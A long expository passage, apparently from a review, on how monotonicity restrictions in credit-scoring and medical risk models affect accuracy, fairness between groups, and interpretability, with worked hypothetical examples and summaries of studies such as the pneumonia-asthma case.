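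A recent medical result supports them. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an EBM with nine other models on a test set of 88,413 people. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant, and the EBM was within that margin of every other model. It also scored the whole test set in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes.

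Some large comparisons, however, find a clear advantage for complex models. Koklev cites a 2015 study in which Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 credit-scoring algorithms on eight retail credit data sets. They found that combinations of many models ranked borrowers better than traditional techniques such as logistic regression. Complex models also lead the current TabArena ratings, and foundation models have widened the gap. When Erickson and colleagues launched the leaderboard in 2025, foundation models did best mainly on small data sets. By October 2026, they held the top ten places overall. Claims from a few years ago that an additive model nearly matched the best alternative were usually based on comparisons with boosted trees, which no longer lead.

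The two sides are partly answering different questions. It takes only one data set on which an additive model does as well as any other model to disprove a strict trade-off, and there are many such data sets. But the leaderboard shows that additive models do worse on average. An Elo rating counts a win by 0.0001 the same as a win by 0.1, so it can make a negligible difference look decisive.

Defenders of simple models can understate the loss of accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Losing a tenth of a model's advantage over chance would lower an AUC of 0.80 to 0.77, which is more than three times the average AUC loss from requiring monotonicity on the Taiwanese data.

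A lender's results on its own applicants matter more to it than the average over 51 data sets. Credit default is noisy, like heart disease, and probably depends less on interactions than bicycle rentals do. A lender can check by training both kinds of model on its own records and comparing their accuracy.

### From AUC to loans

Koklev leaves the effect on profits to future research, so the following example is hypothetical. A lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 10,000 would default, and accepts the 70,000 with the lowest predicted risk. Its unrestricted model has an AUC of 0.800. Requiring monotonicity lowers this by 1.1 per cent, the average reduction on the Taiwanese data, to 0.791. The scores of defaulters and good payers follow bell curves with the same spread.

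| Policy | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 70,000 | 2,970 | 4.2% |
| Monotone model, same number of loans | 70,000 | 3,110 | 4.4% |
| Monotone model, same default rate | 67,800 | 2,880 | 4.2% |

If the lender makes the same number of loans, it has about 140 more defaults. To keep the default rate the same, it must instead refuse about 2,200 more applicants, most of whom would have repaid. If each default costs as much as the lender earns on five good loans, profit falls by about 1.6 per cent with the number of loans unchanged.

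With the 0.2 per cent loss of accuracy measured on Give Me Some Credit, the same lender would have only about 25 extra defaults. Those defaults may cost it less than handling complaints about a score that improves when a borrower pays late.

AUC doesn't show where in the ranking the errors occur, so the real effect could differ from the one in this example. It could be several times larger if monotonicity mainly reorders applicants near the cut-off, and zero if it reorders only applicants far from it. A lender can check this by running both models on past applicants, setting each threshold to accept the same number of people, and counting the defaults. It will have to estimate the outcomes for applicants it refused.

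## What shape restrictions do for fairness between groups

A lender can favour the poorer of any two otherwise identical applicants and still favour richer applicants on average. Suppose a score depends only on region and wealth, and 90 per cent of poor applicants live in region A and 90 per cent of rich applicants in region B.

| | Score in region A | Score in region B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
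| Poor applicants | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Rich applicants | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Poor applicants score 0.1 higher than other applicants within each region but 0.3 lower overall, an example of Simpson's paradox that arises because most of them live in regions where everyone's score is low.

If rich applicants received the scores that poor applicants get in the same regions, they would average 0.75. The gap of 0.30 is therefore the sum of −0.10 from how the score depends on wealth and 0.40 from where people live. A monotonicity restriction on wealth ensures that the wealth part never favours the rich, but it does not limit the part due to where people live.

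### Bounds on the gap

Wang and Gupta prove a limit on the whole gap. Let k be the poorer group, j the richer one, and X the other inputs. If scores are never negative and never fall because a person is poorer, then

E[f | j] ≤ C · E[f | k],

where C is the largest value of the density ratio p(x | j)/p(x | k). In the example, C is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the bound allows rich applicants an average of up to 3.15. That is no limit at all on scores between 0 and 1. If both groups had the same distribution of other inputs, C would be 1 and the poorer group could never have the lower average. But C grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten independent inputs with a ratio of 2 each give a C of 1,024.

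For yes-or-no decisions, the same paper gives a sharper bound that also uses the distribution of accepted applicants. If the scores above are chances of acceptance, the bound on the ratio of acceptance rates is 2.12, and the true ratio is 1.86. By Bayes' theorem, this bound always equals the true ratio times the smallest relative advantage of a poorer applicant, here 0.8/0.7. But an auditor with the data to calculate this bound could usually calculate the true ratio directly.

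Replacing a finished model with the nearest monotone one can't make its average violation worse. The violation between neighboring poverty levels is each level's average score minus that of the next poorer level. When these differences are averaged, the intermediate levels cancel, so only the richest and poorest groups matter. The correction never raises a score in the richest group or lowers one in the poorest.

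With more than two groups, however, the gap between two of them can widen. In a counterexample by Wang and Gupta with four poverty levels, the correction raises scores in a category that contains 90 per cent of the richer of the two middle levels and 10 per cent of the poorer one. The gap between the two levels' average scores grows from 0.85 to 1.2. The result also doesn't cover a model retrained with the restriction, since retraining can change all the other curves.

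Parity doesn't imply monotonicity either. Suppose men and women have the same distribution of heights, and a sports team accepts all men above the median height and all women below it. The team accepts half of each group, yet at every height it accepts everyone of one sex and nobody of the other.

### The school funding measurements

Wang and Gupta measured the effect on their school funding data. They treated four levels of school poverty as groups and recorded the largest amount by which a richer group's selection rate exceeded a poorer group's. For equal opportunity, they compared only projects that the donation website had actually classed as "exciting".

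| Measure | Inputs | Without restriction | With restriction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity violation | 2 | 0.00704 | 0.00017 | 98% |
| Parity violation | 28 | 0.00751 | 0.00261 | 65% |
| Equal opportunity violation | 2 | 0.00707 | 0.00037 | 95% |
| Equal opportunity violation | 28 | 0.00397 | 0.00331 | 17% |

The restriction reduced every violation, but all of them were already below one percentage point. The last reduction, of 0.00066, is probably meaningless because it corresponds to about one project. The test set contained about 7,300 exciting projects, or roughly 1,800 per poverty level if the levels were equally large.

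Wang and Gupta believe the restriction helped less with 28 inputs because the density ratios were less favourable. The two-region example suggests how this happens. If the lender removed region from the model, then without the restriction poor applicants would score 0.35 and rich ones 0.65. The restriction would forbid this, and with equally large groups everyone would get 0.5. Once the lender adds region, the model satisfies the restriction without any change, and the gap of 0.30 returns. A developer can therefore weaken a restriction on wealth by adding inputs correlated with wealth, even if the developer adds them for the legitimate purpose of improving accuracy.

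Wang and Gupta accept that the method is fully effective only if the developer identifies and restricts all relevant inputs. This is difficult for a region or an address, which has no natural order.

### The accuracy cost of equal rates

A developer who wants equal rates can require them directly, but this restriction has its own approximation error. For example, two groups of 100 applicants might have the following chances of repaying.

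| Chance of repaying | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 |

The first-best rule accepts everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, which is 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that the best rule under statistical parity instead uses a separate threshold for each group, because whatever share of a group the lender accepts, it does best to accept the people most likely to repay. The paper is about detaining defendants before trial, where the crime prevented is weighed against the harm of detention, but the same argument applies to lending.

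In the example, the lender can reach parity by lowering the threshold for group 2 to 0.4. It then accepts 20 more people, of whom 12 default and 8 repay, so it makes four more mistakes and loses two percentage points of accuracy. Refusing 20 people in group 1 who repay with probability 0.7 instead would lower accuracy by four points. Equal opportunity lowers it by only 1.1 points. The first-best rule accepts 83 per cent of the good payers in group 1 and 73 per cent of those in group 2, and the lender can close this gap by accepting 11 more people from group 2.

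Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, show that the accuracy lost to a fairness requirement depends on how closely the probability of a good outcome is aligned with the probability of belonging to the group. If the records that predict repayment don't predict group membership, the best unrestricted rule already gives equal rates, and the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy. The lender has to disregard much of what it knows about repayment when the same records predict both.

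Equalized odds, which also requires equal acceptance rates among people who would not repay, can reduce accuracy more. Hardt and colleagues show that the lender can do no better for any group than it does for the group whose outcomes it predicts worst. To equalize the rates, it may have to decide by lottery for applicants whose scores fall between two thresholds. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in being limited by the worst-predicted group, because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data on that group.

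Equal rates can also harm people in every group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, a 2023 paper, gives the example of diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5 per cent. About 85 per cent of all patients exceed that level, but the share varies by race. A clinic that screens exactly 85 per cent of each group would test some low-risk patients in one group and miss some patients who would benefit in another.

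### Proxies for group membership

Regulation B bars American lenders from setting separate thresholds by race or sex. Some methods therefore use group membership during training but leave it out of the finished rule. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tested such a method on 2,000 simulated job applicants. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and past hiring depended only on experience. Women also tended to have longer hair, so the method nearly equalised hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted less experienced men with long hair.

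A monotonicity restriction on experience would not prevent this. The rule adds credit for hair length to credit for experience, so for any given hair length, more experience always helps. The employer would need a separate requirement that hair length has no effect.

Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, which they altered to simulate discrimination against women. The other inputs predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, the method changed 43 acceptances to rejections, including five for women. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4 to 77.6 per cent of men's but could not raise it further. Separate thresholds for men and women raised it to 78.3 per cent with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100 per cent with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1 per cent.

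Proxies for group membership are hard to detect from results alone. Hardt and colleagues construct two populations with the same joint distribution of scores, outcomes and group membership. In one, the best score uses a proxy, such as the languages spoken at home, while in the other it uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment. No test based only on scores, outcomes and group membership can distinguish the populations, so an auditor has to look at the inputs.

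### When equal rates and monotonicity conflict

In the example with two groups of 100, group 1 has more people above every cut-off. A rule that ignores group membership and never gives a person a lower chance of acceptance than someone less likely to repay must accept group 1 at a higher rate, unless it gives everyone the same chance. This is true even if the rule uses lotteries. A lender that wants equal acceptance rates has to use group membership, favor some applicants over others who are more likely to repay, or give everyone the same chance.

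The conflict is less severe when neither group scores higher across the whole distribution. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (Cole and Williamson, 2019) simulates a college that admits a fixed number of students by test score. Both groups have the same average score, but the majority's scores are more spread out, so more of its members are near the top. A neural network trained only to admit the best students gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of admission. Adding a penalty for unequal admission rates reduced the ratio to 1.13, but students scoring between 0.9 and 4.0 then had a lower chance of admission than students scoring 0.9.

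When Cole and Williamson also required monotonicity, the ratio was 1.11 and the reversal disappeared. The monotone network gave more students some chance of admission and made admission less certain for those at the top. The college would have to run a lottery to use it, and would admit weaker students on average than with the first network, since the test predicts performance almost perfectly in this simulation.

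Cole and Williamson then trained monotone and ordinary networks on law school, bail and German credit data, with 100 weightings of accuracy against parity for each. At a given level of disparity between groups, the monotone networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones or slightly less accurate. On the law school data, the ordinary networks with a strong parity penalty gave some students with high grades a lower chance of admission as their test scores rose. Women in these data tended to have higher grades and lower test scores than men, so penalising high test scores was a way to admit more women.

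Some group requirements make reversals the best option even when the lender may use group membership. Suppose the share of accepted applicants who repay must be the same in each group. If 80 per cent of one group repay, any sensible minimum score gives a repayment rate of at least 80 per cent among those accepted. If the required rate is 70 per cent, the lender must refuse some of the group's best applicants. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) proves that the best rule under such a requirement is sometimes to accept only people below a maximum score. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the best attainable combinations of utility and fairness for a wider range of group measures.

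A similar conflict arises between parity and the principle of treating similar people similarly. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proposes accepting some disparity where the most accurate rule with equal rates across groups would break that principle.

### The search for less discriminatory models

The losses above are measured against the first-best rule, which no lender has. Several models are often equally accurate (the Rashomon effect), so a lender can choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists, so firms should have a duty to look for it.

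Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when accuracy rules out equal rates. Let a model's utility be the share of good payers it accepts minus the share of defaulters it accepts. A rule with equal rates and at least the same utility exists if and only if the model's utility is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, n₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good payers and defaulters, and b₁ and b₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with b₁ the higher. For two groups of 1,000 with repayment rates of 80 and 60 per cent, U* is 0.86. Credit models are usually far less accurate than that.

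The theorem supports a search less than it seems to, because it allows rules that nobody could learn, which pick out individual good payers and defaulters using how each loan turned out. Laufer and colleagues therefore tested a realistic search as well. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of the training data and picked the version with the smallest gap on separate data. On census income data, this reduced the gap between groups by about 1 percentage point for random forests, with a small gain in utility, and by 4.5 points for decision trees. For logistic regression, it reduced the gap by 1.7 points but lost a significant amount of utility. On the German credit data, no reduction was statistically significant, partly because the sample is small and the gap was already tiny.

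For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about what American lenders do in practice. Most described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those within 1 to 2 per cent of the best performance. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests also comparing different families of model, and uses mortgage lending as its case study.

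Many lenders tolerate almost no loss of performance. One participant described modellers who would reject an alternative model that scored 0.49 on a common measure of separation because the original scored 0.50. Participants also complained that the same firms let models deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining them. A tolerance of 1 to 2 per cent is about as large as the loss Koklev measured from monotonicity on the Taiwanese data, so a lender that wants both monotonicity and a fairer model may have to decide how to divide that tolerance between them.

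Monotonicity also shrinks the set of models that the lender can search. The least discriminatory model of a given accuracy may reward some applicants for paying late, and a lender that requires monotonicity cannot use it. Lenders may also have less incentive to search now. Black and colleagues found that fear of supervisory examinations was the main reason for searching, but they collected their data before the CFPB removed the effects test.

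### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simple rules are worse than necessary for both efficiency and equity. In their model, a college admits a fixed share of applicants. Efficiency is the average productivity of those it admits, and equity is the share of them from a disadvantaged group. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells by the values of some features and ignores the rest, as a small decision tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average productivity.

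Suppose a college has 75 places and 150 applicants with the same grades. Applicants with strong essays have a productivity of 0.9, and those with weak essays have a productivity of 0.5. The advantaged group has 60 strong and 40 weak essays, and the disadvantaged group has 20 strong and 30 weak ones.

| Rule | Average productivity | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays, admit by lottery | 0.713 | 33% |
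| Ignore essays, use group membership to predict productivity | 0.740 | 0% |
| Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then hold a lottery | 0.742 | 44% |
| Rank everyone by essay | 0.900 | 25% |

The third rule does better than the lottery on both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule can be improved in this way. The second row illustrates their other result. A college that reads the essays learns nothing more from group membership, but one that ignores them can raise productivity by favouring the advantaged group. They compare this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers relied more on race.

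The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Group membership must have no effect on productivity once all features are known, and the advantaged group's relative share must rise with productivity at every step. The college must also know true productivity, so the theorem does not account for estimation error.

The theorem also doesn't imply that every more complex rule is fairer. In the table, ranking everyone by essay lowers the disadvantaged group's share from 33 to 25 per cent. The rule that improves both measures treats applicants with identical records differently depending on their group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this as a way to undo harm from simplification, and note that the groups may be defined by something lawful to use, such as geography. A lender can't lawfully use race or sex this way.

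Many interpretable models fall outside the definition. A scorecard that adds points for every input doesn't sort people into cells of this kind, and a monotone model need not either. But the same mechanism can still operate in these models. For example, when isotonic regression merges people with one and two late payments, group membership may help predict which of them are likelier to repay. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, discusses the theorem alongside experiments in which the trade-off between fairness and interpretability was complex and depended on the data.

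### Biased outcome records

All these comparisons assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. If those outcomes are biased, a restriction can lower measured accuracy while raising true accuracy. Wang and Gupta illustrate this with imagined recruiters who mark down older candidates, but don't measure the effect. The following numbers are invented.

| Years of experience | Share of candidates | True chance of doing well | Recorded chance |
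|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 to 20 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Over 20 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The recruiters wrongly reject 40 per cent of the good candidates in the oldest group. An unrestricted model learns to reject that group. The best monotone rule accepts it, which lowers measured accuracy by 3.2 percentage points but raises true accuracy by 8 points.

In general, reversing a decision raises true accuracy only if bias has pushed the recorded chance across the cut-off. The restriction must also lead the model to reverse the right decision. Suppose 60 per cent of candidates have over 20 years of experience and each of the other groups makes up 20 per cent. The monotone rule that best fits the records then refuses everybody. The recruiters' prejudice now also affects people with 10 to 20 years of experience, and true accuracy falls by 4 points.

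Monotonicity does not correct bias that preserves the order of applicants within a group. In their admissions experiment, Lipton and colleagues changed 25 per cent of admitted women's labels to rejections. This lowers every woman's recorded chance of admission by a quarter, so a woman with better test scores still has a higher recorded chance than one with worse scores. A lower threshold for women would correct the bias exactly, because a true chance of 0.5 is recorded as 0.375. Requiring equal admission rates would come close in this case, because men's and women's original rates were within one percentage point of each other. Where the true rates differ, this requirement would correct too much or too little. Lipton and colleagues used the altered data to compare methods and did not report how many of the original decisions each one restored.

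Loan repayment is less open to prejudice than a recruiter's rating, but lenders observe it only for the applicants they accept. If a lender accepted people five months behind on payments only when a loan officer knew something reassuring about them, its records would make the whole group look safer than it is. A monotone model trained on these records could be more accurate for new applicants than its test results suggest.

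A developer can't tell from the biased records whether this is happening. If the oldest candidates in the table really had a 0.42 chance of doing well, the records would look the same, and the restriction would lower true accuracy by 3.2 points. To find out, an employer could hide the candidates' ages and have people rate a sample of the CVs again. A lender could accept a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and record how many repay.

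## What shape restrictions do for interpretability

If a credit score is monotone in late payments, a reader knows that an extra late payment never raises anyone's score, whatever else is on the record. But the reader learns only the direction of the effect. A second late payment may take 5 points from a tenant and 40 from a homeowner, and the reader can't work out either number, or why the lender treats the two differently, from the restriction alone.

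Researchers often measure how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its output, a task known as simulation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes one version, counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees a record and the model's output, then predicts the output after a change to the record. Knowing that the model is monotone lets the person answer only some of these questions. An applicant refused a loan with two late payments can be sure that three would also have led to a refusal, but can't tell whether one would have led to approval. If the change combines fewer late payments with a lower income, monotonicity doesn't determine the output.

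### Models that people can read in full

A reader can answer all of these questions from a scorecard. On Poretschkin and Naeven's semi-automated card, the first payment 30 to 59 days late takes 21 points off every applicant's score, so an applicant can work out whether a higher income makes up for it. Small trees are just as easy to follow. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) shows that a sparse additive model made of step functions converts into a tree with at most one level of questions per input. Such a tree has at most 27 final groups with three inputs of three bins each, but could have almost ten million with ten inputs of five bins each, so it is readable only if the model is very sparse.

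Nobody can read hundreds of boosted trees, even if the model is monotone. Readability and monotonicity are separate benefits, and sometimes a lender can't have both in full. For example, strong pairwise monotonicity requires a serious delinquency to count at least as much as a mild one, and this is often impossible in a useful additive model. Chen and Ye therefore put the delinquency counts into one joint function and keep a separate curve for each other input. On the Give Me Some Credit data, this model had an AUC of 0.802, against 0.800 for their monotone additive model, so the condition didn't reduce accuracy. But the model is harder to read, because nobody can draw a function of three counts as a single curve.

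### Reasons for refusal

American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and many applicants will treat those reasons as advice. With an unrestricted model, following this advice can lower their score. On the invented scorecard below, the pass mark is 100. One applicant uses 70 per cent of their card limit and has 83 points from other inputs.

| Share of card limit used | Unrestricted points | Applicant's total | Monotone points | Applicant's total |
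|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 30 | 113 | 30 | 113 |
| 31–60% | 6 | 89 | 9 | 92 |
| Over 60% | 12 | 95 | 9 | 92 |

Applicants who barely pass score an average of 24 points for card use. This applicant scores 12 on the unrestricted scorecard and doesn't fall as far below the average on any other input, so the lender correctly gives card use as the main reason for the refusal. The applicant then pays off some of the debt and reduces card use to 45 per cent, which lowers the total score from 95 to 89.

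The monotone card merges the two groups that were in the wrong order, so the same repayment leaves the total at 92. Improving the named input can't lower the score, but won't raise it until the applicant reaches 30 per cent. The guarantee covers only the inputs the lender has restricted, so if the notice names an unrestricted one, such as length of residence, the applicant can't be sure which direction would help.

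Monotonicity also makes counterfactual explanations more useful. These describe a change that would have led to a different decision, such as using only 25 per cent of the card limit. In a monotone model, any lower percentage would also work, so a single example gives the applicant a range. In an unrestricted model, an applicant who used 20 per cent might still be refused. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations that give ranges. Participants relied on the system more with these explanations than with none, but only when they could see all the inputs. Explanations with a single value had no statistically significant effect.

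### Actions that change several inputs

Repaying a loan can lower even a monotone score, because it changes several inputs at once. Suppose a monotone score rises with lower debt, more open accounts and a higher average age of those accounts. A borrower has three accounts that are 2, 4 and 15 years old, and pays off the oldest, a loan with €5,000 outstanding. The lower debt raises the score, but the loan account closes, so the number of open accounts falls from three to two and their average age falls from 7 years to 3. The score falls if these two changes outweigh the effect of the lower debt.

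| Input | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt | €8,000 | €3,000 | +12 |
| Open accounts | 3 | 2 | −6 |
| Average age of open accounts | 7 years | 3 years | −10 |

The score falls by 4 points, although it responds to each input in the right direction. If the lender had given "total debt" as the reason for an earlier refusal, the borrower could reasonably feel misled.

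*Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a tool that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes. Users could change their weight while their cholesterol stayed fixed, although losing weight may change both. The altered record may then be unlike any in the training data, which makes the prediction unreliable. The researchers recommend modelling such links and letting users change their diet or exercise instead of their weight alone. A lender can similarly run the model on the full record as it would look after the repayment, and recommend the repayment only if the score rises.

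### Experiments with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on simple models, four in all, with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. One group had no help. The other four each had a linear model with two or eight inputs and visible or hidden coefficients. The models made almost identical predictions, so these four groups differed only in what they saw.

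People who saw the two-input model's coefficients were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input model with hidden coefficients. Participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted the model's estimates.

Visible coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

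The other two experiments suggest that this was probably because the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Participants who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments if they made their own estimate before seeing the model. When a message pointed out the odd layout, the difference between participants who saw the coefficients and those who didn't almost disappeared. A bank could therefore ask loan officers to judge an application before they see the score.

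These experiments can't show whether monotonicity helps, because every model they used was linear and therefore monotone in every input. They do show that a monotone model can still get the size of an effect wrong. The predicted price rose with each additional bathroom, as it should, but by far too much for a one-bedroom apartment.

A simple form doesn't always help people predict a model's output either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and see how the predictions changed. They predicted the output only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help, even for linear models. Those models gave a weight to each word in a text, so they had far more inputs than a scorecard. With tabular data, *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that one common method of explaining single predictions did help people predict the output. *Challenging common interpretability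 assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) instead tested whether people could recognise the more accurate model, and found no evidence that the number of inputs made a difference.

The type of plot may also affect how well people understand a model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces the heat maps for pairs of inputs in an additive model with separate curves, such as one for the hour's effect on bicycle rentals on working days and another for days off. In a study, 25 people answered 54 per cent of questions about the hour correctly with the curves and 34 per cent with the heat maps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the figures were 65 and 31 per cent. The researchers were testing their own method and didn't vary the order of the two formats, so practice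 may have affected the result.

The diabetes study by Ngai and colleagues comes closest to testing monotonicity. They interviewed 15 people, most of whom had a background in science or technology, about an unrestricted boosted-tree model's predictions for a sample patient. The predicted risk sometimes rose when participants lowered the patient's weight. One participant wanted to trust the model more "if it did what I thought it was going to do". Another planned to look up whether the effect was real.

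This suggests that reversals reduce trust, but the researchers didn't compare the model with a monotone version. A monotone model might not have satisfied everyone. One participant also lost confidence because smoking had no effect and several weights gave the same risk, and monotonicity allows flat stretches like these. More trust isn't always good, because people may trust a monotone model when it is wrong.

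None of these experiments varies monotonicity. A direct test would give two groups the same kind of model, trained with the restriction for one group and without it for the other. Participants would predict the effect of changes to a record, advise an applicant and look for mistakes. Until someone runs such a test, the case that monotonicity helps people understand a model rests mainly on what it logically guarantees.

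### Asthma and the risk of death

A pattern that contradicts expectations can be informative. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

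The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The model plainly showed the asthma pattern, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease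 too, but nobody knew at the time because the rule-based method had no rules about them.

A monotonicity restriction on asthma would have removed the false reassurance but would not have produced the correct risk. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have asthma, and 5 per cent of them die with intensive care but 20 per cent would die without it. Among other patients, 11 per cent die. An unrestricted model predicts a risk of 5 per cent for asthmatic patients. If the predicted risk may not fall with asthma, the best-fitting model ignores asthma and predicts 10.4 per cent for everyone. A hospital that admits patients whose predicted risk is above 15 per cent would send the asthmatic patients home under either model. To predict 20 per cent, the developer needs medical knowledge or data on patients who didn't receive intensive care.

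The restriction would also have left the effects of chest pain and lung disease in place unless someone had thought to restrict those inputs too. A developer who restricted all these inputs from the start might never have learned that treatment was distorting the data.

### What a restriction can hide

*MonoNet* (2019) argues that an interpretable model can reveal a bias in the data only if it is flexible enough to represent it. The same is true of errors in the records. In the pneumonia data, the strange shape of the heart rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The recorded rate was 0 for 91 per cent of patients, apparently because the hospitals had entered that value for everyone whose rate seemed normal.

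A shape restriction can make a data error look like a sensible result. Suppose a lender enters 99 when an applicant's number of late payments is unknown, and these applicants repay about as often as the average borrower. In an unrestricted model, predicted risk rises with late payments and then drops sharply at 99, which should prompt someone to ask why. A monotone model gives these applicants at least as high a risk as people with many late payments. The curve looks right, and the lender refuses these applicants because its own records are incomplete.

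A monotonicity constraint can hide a real effect even when its direction is well supported. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk fell slightly after age 100. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, uses monotonicity to remove this drop, which is reasonable because the data contain very few people of that age. But Caruana and colleagues also suggest that people who live this long may have rare genetic traits that help them survive.

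Whether a pattern is a mistake also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana considers the unedited pneumonia model correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

### Choosing and recording a direction

Caruana advises training a readable model on all the inputs, including suspect ones, then studying its curves and only then editing it. If developers remove asthma before training, the model can recover part of its effect from related inputs, such as wheezing, where that effect is harder to notice. Caruana also recommends giving missing values their own code and comparing the curves with those from other data, such as other years. The right response to a reversal depends on what caused it.

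| Likely cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records | Wide error bars, and no reversal in other years | Impose the expected direction |
| Faulty or special codes | A jump at a value such as 0 or 99 | Correct the data and retrain |
| Past treatment or selection | Experts know that these people received special care or extra checks | Edit the effect using outside evidence, or collect better data |
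| A real difference in risk | The reversal persists in other years and has a plausible explanation | Leave the input unrestricted, unless a norm forbids the pattern |

This inspection gets harder as the number of terms grows. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which a doctor can look through in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000 terms, and examined only the most important terms for individual patients. A developer with so many inputs can search automatically for reversals to decide which curves to read.

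A lender with enough records can keep the bounds on estimation error valid by inspecting the curves on one part of the data and training the final model on another.

Koklev restricts an input only if economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data support the direction. Koklev also checks that the numbers coding an input run in the intended order. If a lender codes long employment as 1 and short employment as 5, a restriction meant to reward long employment will do the opposite. Training with the directions reversed can help catch such errors. If a restriction reduces accuracy about as much as its reverse does, Koklev advises reconsidering it.

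After training, Koklev compares the curves with and without the restrictions. On the Taiwanese credit data, the unrestricted model showed dips in risk as payment delays grew, which Koklev calls spurious, and the restrictions removed them. But the nine restrictions on these data also measurably lowered AUC, so some of the patterns they removed probably helped to predict default, though plots alone can't show which ones.

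Koklev publishes a list of every restricted input with its direction and the economic reason for it. A bank should also record who chose the direction and whether they meant it as a belief about risk or as a norm, and keep the curve fitted without the restriction. An entry for payment delays might state that the credit policy committee chose the restriction as a norm, and that without it, estimated risk fell between the third and fifth months of delay, based on data from 40 borrowers.
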